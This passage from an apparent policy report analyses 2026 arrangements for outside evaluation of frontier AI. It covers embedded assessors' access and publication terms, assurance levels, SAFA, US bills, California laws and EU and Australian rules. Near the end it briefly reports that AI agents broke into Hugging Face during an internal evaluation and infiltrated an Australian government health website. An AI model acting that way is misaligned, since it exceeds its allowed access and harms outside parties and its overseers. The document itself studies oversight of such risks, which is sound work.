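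A further clause governs what Apollo can do with what it hears. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo would have two ways to publish this:

- OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement.
- Apollo finds logs or other evidence that show the gap.

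If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding and Apollo has no access to the logs, the finding stays out of the report. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Some rule like this is reasonable, since an employee may misremember or know only part of the story. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing, but they do so to make managers responsible for what they tell the auditor. OpenAI's clause instead lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report. The clause would do less harm if Apollo could always look for the supporting evidence itself, so its effect depends on the limits on Apollo's access.

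### Redaction and publication

OpenAI's publication terms have become less restrictive within a year. In 2025, its outside testers needed its approval to publish. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could publish a summary but could not independently disclose redactions. Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce control their conclusions and can tell readers when a redaction affected those conclusions.

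OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, each with a list of questions it could not assess. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits on its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. The right protects readers from mistaking missing evidence for a finding that there is no problem. But if OpenAI removes the evidence for an alarming conclusion, readers may learn of the removal and still have no way to judge whether the conclusion is right.

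Transluce's terms let OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so this wording is much broader than the categories in Anthropic's agreement with METR. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can complain to OpenAI's executives or to that committee. Transluce says the committee is independent of management, but no one outside OpenAI's structure settles disputes.

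The most restrictive clause bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models are a main reason for having embedded assessors, since other outsiders can test a model once it is on sale. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, the board committee will hear about it but the public won't. The PCAOB publishes its confidential criticisms of an audit firm if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months, but Transluce's announcement mentions no such deadline.

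OpenAI can justify some secrecy about unreleased models, because a detailed report could reveal its plans or help attackers. Those risks are grounds for redacting details or delaying publication, but not for banning all results, including findings that would neither reveal its plans nor help attackers.

### Conflicts, money and numbers

OpenAI's protocol provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period delays a move between an evaluator and a company. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. An assessor who hopes to join OpenAI next year may go easy on it, and a former OpenAI employee may assess work they helped do.

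Goodfire has the most complicated ties. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire announced in February. Goodfire's managers believed the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. That sum is small for both companies, and the larger conflict of interest is that OpenAI could become an important customer or make another offer.

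Anthropic's conditions for its own evaluators are stricter, at least on paper. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer and must not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. Goodfire would presumably not qualify to evaluate Anthropic.

The non-profits take less money from the companies. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace. METR follows a similar rule. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered payment to all its third-party assessors, some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

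Evaluators who refuse payment from the company they evaluate avoid the incentive that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat, but they then need money from elsewhere, such as donors. They also need access to the company. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but still have details to settle, so Transluce will have to write its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second. It has promised to document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to see whether access shrinks after a critical report.

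METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 people between them, compared with the PCAOB's 480 inspectors. Those inspectors could also rely on existing standards, while embedded assessors have to invent many of their methods. METR has agreed to work at both companies, which lets it compare them but makes two of the main developers partly dependent on one organisation's judgement and available time.

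### Which powers moved

| Power | OpenAI's November agreements | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Not moved. OpenAI writes its own safety rules | Not moved. Anthropic writes its own safety policy |
| Running the evaluation | Partly moved. Assessors run their own tests within an agreed scope | Largely moved for the risks METR studies, though Anthropic also assesses them |
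| Getting the evidence | Partly moved. OpenAI chooses the models and many of the interviewees, and decides on requests for more | Largely moved, apart from three protected categories |
| Publishing the result | Partly moved. Assessors write their conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and Transluce cannot report on internal models | Largely moved. Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories |
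| Attaching consequences | Not moved. No assessor can stop training or a release | Not moved. METR cannot stop training or a release |

The agreements moved these powers by contract, which a company could decline to renew. OpenAI says the assessments also support its promises to the US government under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several developers signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for acting when "no one was forcing" it, but suspected that it was using the accord to retreat from Altman's stronger pledge. ITPro saw political pressure behind the programme. That pressure was real even though the accord was voluntary, and the self-regulation model predicts that a company in this position would offer about as much as it needed to satisfy the government.

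In the forum-shopping model, strictness is a property of the certifier, so a distrusted company has to pick a strict one. The model needs adjusting for these agreements, where the contract also matters. OpenAI chose organisations with good reputations, a choice that even critics of the programme such as Mowshowitz approved of, but it then limited what most of them could see or publish. Unless readers know the terms, a company can therefore benefit from a strict evaluator's reputation while the contract makes the evaluation less strict. Apollo and Transluce reduced this risk by publishing their terms in some detail.

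### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers should place in an assessment. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so the assessors helped design the scale that others may use to judge their work.

- AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
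- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of risks across the company.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, taking fewer assumptions for granted and examining the company's systems and processes more completely.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

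Suppose a company claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do internally. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on examples that the company supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor might read the code and question the engineers to find out whether any agents run unmonitored. An AAL-4 auditor would have to make sure that the company was not running agents on computers it had failed to mention. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

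They have not rated the 2026 agreements, but their descriptions put Transluce's pilot at AAL-1. Transluce will see more internal material than most earlier testers did, but it will spend six weeks on selected tests and a handful of models, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant further access.

Apollo's assessment is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covers training and internal use as well as finished models, which is a clear advance on pre-release tests. But OpenAI chooses the interviewees and can keep their statements out of the report by declining to attest to them, so Apollo still depends heavily on the company. METR's work at OpenAI is also between the two levels, because METR can set its own priorities but only within one training run. If the second assessment goes ahead, it will add a check on OpenAI's monitors and bring the work closer to AAL-2.

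METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest to AAL-2. METR's staff can look for evidence themselves, and they examine the company's incidents and practices as well as its models. The arrangement falls short in coverage because METR concentrates on loss of control, whereas an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it would also consider misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. SecureBio's review covers part of the misuse risk, but at the lowest level of access.

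Goodfire's work does not fit on the scale because it is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers rather than to give outsiders confidence in a claim.

The rating would also need updating. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding should expire once its assumptions no longer hold, which for an AI system can happen within days or weeks. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January at the earliest, and OpenAI may have changed its models or its tests by the time the report comes out. A permanent team could update its findings, but only while the company let it stay.

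## Who will write the safety standards for frontier AI

The outside teams at OpenAI and Anthropic can check what the companies do, but the companies still write their own safety rules. In 2026, several others offered to write some of them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a joint standards body, members of Congress drafted bills, and California passed two laws on AI auditing. Abroad, the EU gained the power to enforce its rules, and Australia announced a regulator. Many of these arrangements were still proposals in early December.

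### Hassabis's plan for a regulator

The industry's plan began with Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind when he published it in July 2026 and is now its chair. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for it and the US government would supervise it. The plan had two stages:

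1. Developers would voluntarily share their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and deception.
2. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could make them compulsory. A model would then have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

Independent members would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The rules would cover every frontier model, including foreign ones and those with public weights. Hassabis wanted the body to start work by the end of the year.

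A voluntary stage lets testers correct their mistakes before a wrong result can keep a product off the market. But it matters who decides when the tests are good enough to become compulsory, because developers could keep finding faults in them. Some would be real, like the errors in SWE-bench and FrontierMath.

The heads of the other two companies also wanted outsiders to test models before release, but they proposed different regulators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block releases. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum, like the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites. It would certify companies and countries, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. They disagreed mainly over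 who should impose consequences for a bad test result, and how soon.

### How the plan lost its public supervisor

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

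The companies first wanted a federal supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had considered a public-private regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

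SAFA would therefore lack two of FINRA's most important features, compulsory membership and a public supervisor. An AI company could leave SAFA after a bad result, and no public authority could overrule a standard that was too lenient. SAFA's founders did ask for a public supervisor.

Accounts of SAFA's progress differ. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. 李 reports that some of the candidates under discussion had not heard from the working group. Neither account says that SAFA had opened. In November, OpenAI was still saying that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, a gap SAFA might be expected to fill. SAFA is best treated as a plan until its founders announce that it has started work.

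### What SAFA would do

The working group gave SAFA four main tasks, according to 李:

- support tests by third parties before a model's release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require;
- certify auditors.

The group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. SAFA would set the threshold for what counts as a frontier model, and so decide which companies needed an evaluation. The group did not expect the first round to include Meta or many open-source developers, though they could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. Stan adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

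Certifying auditors could be SAFA's most important task, because it would let SAFA influence every audit without carrying out any. Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid among the people being discussed as scientific advisers. Beth Barnes runs METR, which SAFA might have to certify. Paul Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal body that tests AI models. Both have rare expertise, but each would have to stay out of some decisions.

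The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft that also works on safety standards. SAFA is supposed to be better able to act on those standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names nine standards groups that the company takes part in, including the Forum. The newest, the Appia Foundation, aims to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. Most of the nine cover narrower subjects than SAFA would, so not all of them compete with it. But a company that takes part in many groups can put its effort into the one that suits it best.

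The best argument for an industry body is that it could start soon and its staff would understand the systems they tested. Developers have most of the relevant engineers and computers, and they can pay for more. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the funding to attract good staff and cover large-scale tests.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who would write the guardrails and whose interests they would protect, not to guardrails themselves. Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, but his complaint fits the facts so far, since three companies were choosing the leaders and drafting the criteria for everyone else. Meta objected to any industry-wide coordination. According to ETV Bharat, Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products,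 which would leave authority where it is now.

### Federal power without a federal standard

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models by agreement with their developers. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt CAISI has the expertise or money for increasingly complex models. Some of them may prefer an industry-run body, but OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI.

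In the summer of 2026 the government showed that it could stop a release without having a written safety standard. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly after talks and tests with the Commerce Department.

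Victorian boiler inspectors knew what a safe boiler looked like but could not shut down a dangerous one. The Commerce Department had the opposite problem. It could stop a model, but Axios reports that Anthropic had no established rules or procedure to follow. This gives developers a commercial reason to want a standard, because a company cannot plan a launch that depends on an official's judgement rather than a known test.

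The administration's broader policy is still self-regulation. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan that focuses on internal controls and independent audits. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

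| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards are in place. They might use that month to learn how the company works, but they could also end up helping to write the standards they will later apply. Each company will hire its own auditor, so the accord also repeats the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, where the audited company pays the auditor. Audits under the accord might still reveal a lot if the auditors can publish what they find and a company cannot easily replace them.

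### The FRONTIER Act and its competitors

Congress could require audits by law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI rules for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

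That draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. They would also have to publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. The duties would depend on the developer's size.

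The dispute over state law continued. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, creating a "federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress required an audit every two years and California required one every year, the original bill would block California's requirement, while Trahan's outline would preserve it.

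If federal law set only a minimum, a strict state could raise standards across the country, as long as developers followed its rules nationwide. Developers would prefer a single national rule because it is cheaper to follow and they could focus their lobbying on one legislature. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

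Neither proposal was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. In early December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

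Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support an AI bill. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

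The developers have asked for legislation too. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) summarises Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, published on 30 November. His suggestions for Congress included compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and the power to block training or releases. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that their smaller competitors could not afford. The size of the problem depends on where the law sets its threshold. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year:

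| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% |

A rule that applied to all three companies would ruin the smallest and hardly affect the largest. Exempting the smallest would remove most of that harm, but some safety advocates worry about exempting smaller models because anyone can download some of them and strip out the safeguards.

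The strongest argument for federal law is that it could bind every developer in the country, including one that refused to join SAFA. Voters can also remove the legislators who write it. The main objection in 2026 was that AI models were changing within months, while Congress had yet to agree on an outline for a law and might have to overcome a veto.

### California sets rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may evaluate AI, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. These laws mainly regulate the evaluators, so they would be of limited use if companies kept writing the standards that the evaluators apply.

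On 18 November, Newsom published expert recommendations that would fill this gap. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to accept independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Most of the recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

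California is a plausible gatekeeper because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all headquartered there. Illinois's SB 315 also contains an audit requirement. State laws could therefore pressure developers even if Congress did nothing. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments.

The usual objection to state rules is that one state would regulate the whole country, and that 50 states might make conflicting rules. Federal politicians can also block state legislation. In February, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate. The original FRONTIER Act would probably also block California's proposed audit rules, although a power to shut down models less clearly falls within the three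 subjects the Act reserves for the federal government.

### Europe's enforcement powers

The EU's AI Act lets public officials compel what the American arrangements mostly leave to agreement. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

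The EU has also gone further than the United States in writing the standard, through its code of practice. The companies still do most of the testing, but the AI Office does not have to accept their results. A developer could avoid these rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a large market. The more immediate question is whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to interpret the evidence it can demand and find problems that a developer has missed or hidden.

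Britain has technical expertise but no equivalent law, so its AI Security Institute cannot block a release. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that King Charles launched industry-backed principles on 4 December. The principles were not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

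### The Paris call and Australia's plan

In November, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories would also develop common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

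Gomez's company, Cohere, accepted independent testing and common standards when it signed an agreement with governments and several other developers. His objection to SAFA was therefore probably about who controlled the American plan.

Australia announced binding rules on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that would work with the country's AI Safety Institute and impose "significant penalties". Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to secure and assess their models, permit independent evaluations, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. The government had not yet published a draft law or a start date, or said which models the rules would cover.

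On the same day, Australia published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website. The incident is a strong argument for regulation outside the United States, because Australians could not vote for the members of Congress who might regulate OpenAI and had no say in SAFA.

In September, more than 20 countries and the EU similarly called for binding international oversight to replace corporate self-regulation. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that a UN envoy later suggested minimum testing standards and certified auditors, as in accounting. But an international agreement without the United States and China would leave out the two leading AI powers. At the same conference, the US national cyber director rejected handing cybersecurity over to slow international institutions.

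Countries can influence developers without a treaty if they control access to a market that developers want. This works better for the EU than for Australia, unless smaller countries adopt the same rule. A shared standard would also make compliance cheaper, which gives developers one reason to prefer it to a dozen national ones.

### The five powers compared

The next table covers what existed in early December 2026. The auditors under the American accord were due by the end of that month.

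| Power | US: CAISI and the accord | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Companies write their own internal standards | The AI Act sets duties, and a code explains how to meet them | No binding standard for developers |
| Running the evaluation | CAISI tests some models, and companies will hire auditors | Developers do most tests, but the Office can run its own | The institute tests some models |
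| Getting the evidence | By agreement with the company | The Office can demand documents and access | By agreement with the company |
| Publishing the result | Mostly the companies | Developers report mainly to the Office | The institute publishes some results |
| Attaching consequences | None under the accord, but Commerce has used export controls | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal | None |

The proposals would divide the same powers differently:

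| Power | Hassabis's body | SAFA | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The new body, under federal supervision | SAFA | Congress sets national duties | The state |
| Running the evaluation | The new body | Third parties, and perhaps SAFA | Independent auditors | Independent testers |
| Getting the evidence | Developers share models, voluntarily at first | Terms not announced | Audits required by law | Testing required by law |
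| Publishing the result | Unclear | Rules for incident reports | Model cards and incident reports | More incident reporting |
| Attaching consequences | None at first, then no US release without a pass | Not announced | Legal duties on developers | Emergency shutdown orders |

SAFA and the California recommendations could work together. SAFA might write detailed tests faster than a legislature could, and the state could make passing them a legal requirement, as American states did with the boiler code. The state would have to keep the right to reject weak tests. Otherwise, it would be enforcing whatever the companies had agreed on.

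These plans give the least attention to publishing test results. Most deal with incident reports, which come after something has gone wrong. It is unclear from the accounts of SAFA whether the public would learn that a model had failed a test. Car ratings worked because of pressure from buyers, which confidential results would not create.

### Models that nobody has released

Some of these arrangements would apply too late to prevent the kind of incident that made them politically urgent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model during an internal evaluation. Hassabis proposed testing models up to 30 days before release, and such a test might not have happened by then.

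The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, has a similar gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so either limit might have excluded the breach.

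The revenue test adds to the problem. A system is covered only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and it earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The thresholds spare small companies, but a new model has no revenue before its release, so even a dangerous one is not covered then. A threshold based on the developer's total revenue would protect small companies without exempting large companies' newest models.

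Several proposals would apply earlier in development. California's experts propose independent testing throughout training, and Australia proposes security controls at every stage of development. Amodei's suggested pause would apply before a company uses one model to develop the next. These rules would intrude more on trade secrets and daily research, so developers are likely to resist the details even if they support the principle. The case for public authority is strongest at these earlier stages, because customers cannot punish a company for risks in a product they have never seen.

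### Three ways to read SAFA

SAFA could turn out to be a rival standard, reformed self-regulation or a first step towards a public regulator. It currently has features of all three.

SAFA could become a rival to rules that the companies do not control. Its certificates for auditors could compete with California's registry, much as timber companies' schemes competed with the FSC. SAFA would do well if gatekeepers accepted either certificate, because developers could then choose the cheaper one. But the timber industry created its schemes when an independent standard already existed, while California's registry was only just starting. SAFA's founders also sought federal supervision first, which a company hoping to escape outside standards would be unlikely to do.

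SAFA looks more like self-regulation, since an industry would pay for rules its members follow. But the self-regulation model depends on a credible threat from government, and federal action seemed unlikely when the plan took shape in September. The companies may have expected the threat to grow after the elections, or worried more about action by the states. They may also have been responding to the summer's incidents and to fears among their own staff, neither of which the model includes.

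The plan's history partly supports the third reading. Hassabis proposed that voluntary tests become compulsory, and the White House asked the companies to agree among themselves before it did more. But SAFA's founders will find it easier to praise regulation in general than to support a bill that lets someone else reject their rules.

Future events should help to tell the three apart:

| What to watch | Rival standard | Self-regulation to keep the government out | First step |
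|---|---|---|---|
| Congress debates compulsory audits | Founders ask for SAFA's certificates to count instead of public ones | SAFA tightens its rules while founders argue that a law is unnecessary | Founders support a law that gives a public agency the final say |
| The bill fails | SAFA keeps trying to attract companies from other schemes | SAFA relaxes its rules or delays new ones | The rules stay in place and founders keep asking for a supervisor |
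| California approves auditors | SAFA promotes easier terms for its own | SAFA copies the state's terms while the threat lasts | SAFA requires its auditors to meet the state's terms |
| A founder's model fails a test | The founder uses another scheme's certificate | SAFA and the founder settle the matter privately | SAFA publishes the result and refers it to a regulator |

The reaction to a failed bill would be the most informative, since all three kinds of body have reasons to look strict while Congress is paying attention. It would take time to observe, because SAFA would need standards in force before anyone could tell whether it had relaxed them. A small change in how it scored a test might also be harder to notice than a change in the written rule.

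SAFA's founding documents could provide earlier evidence. They should show who appoints the board, whether the founders can dismiss it and whether a company can leave during an evaluation. If the founders' contributions are fixed for several years, the founders cannot stop paying after a bad result. Seats for Cohere, Meta and open-source developers would partly answer the charge that SAFA is a cartel, but if AI companies held most of the votes, the industry would still control the body that judges it. Hassabis's original plan called for an independent majority, so a board without one would mean the founders had withdrawn part of what he offered.
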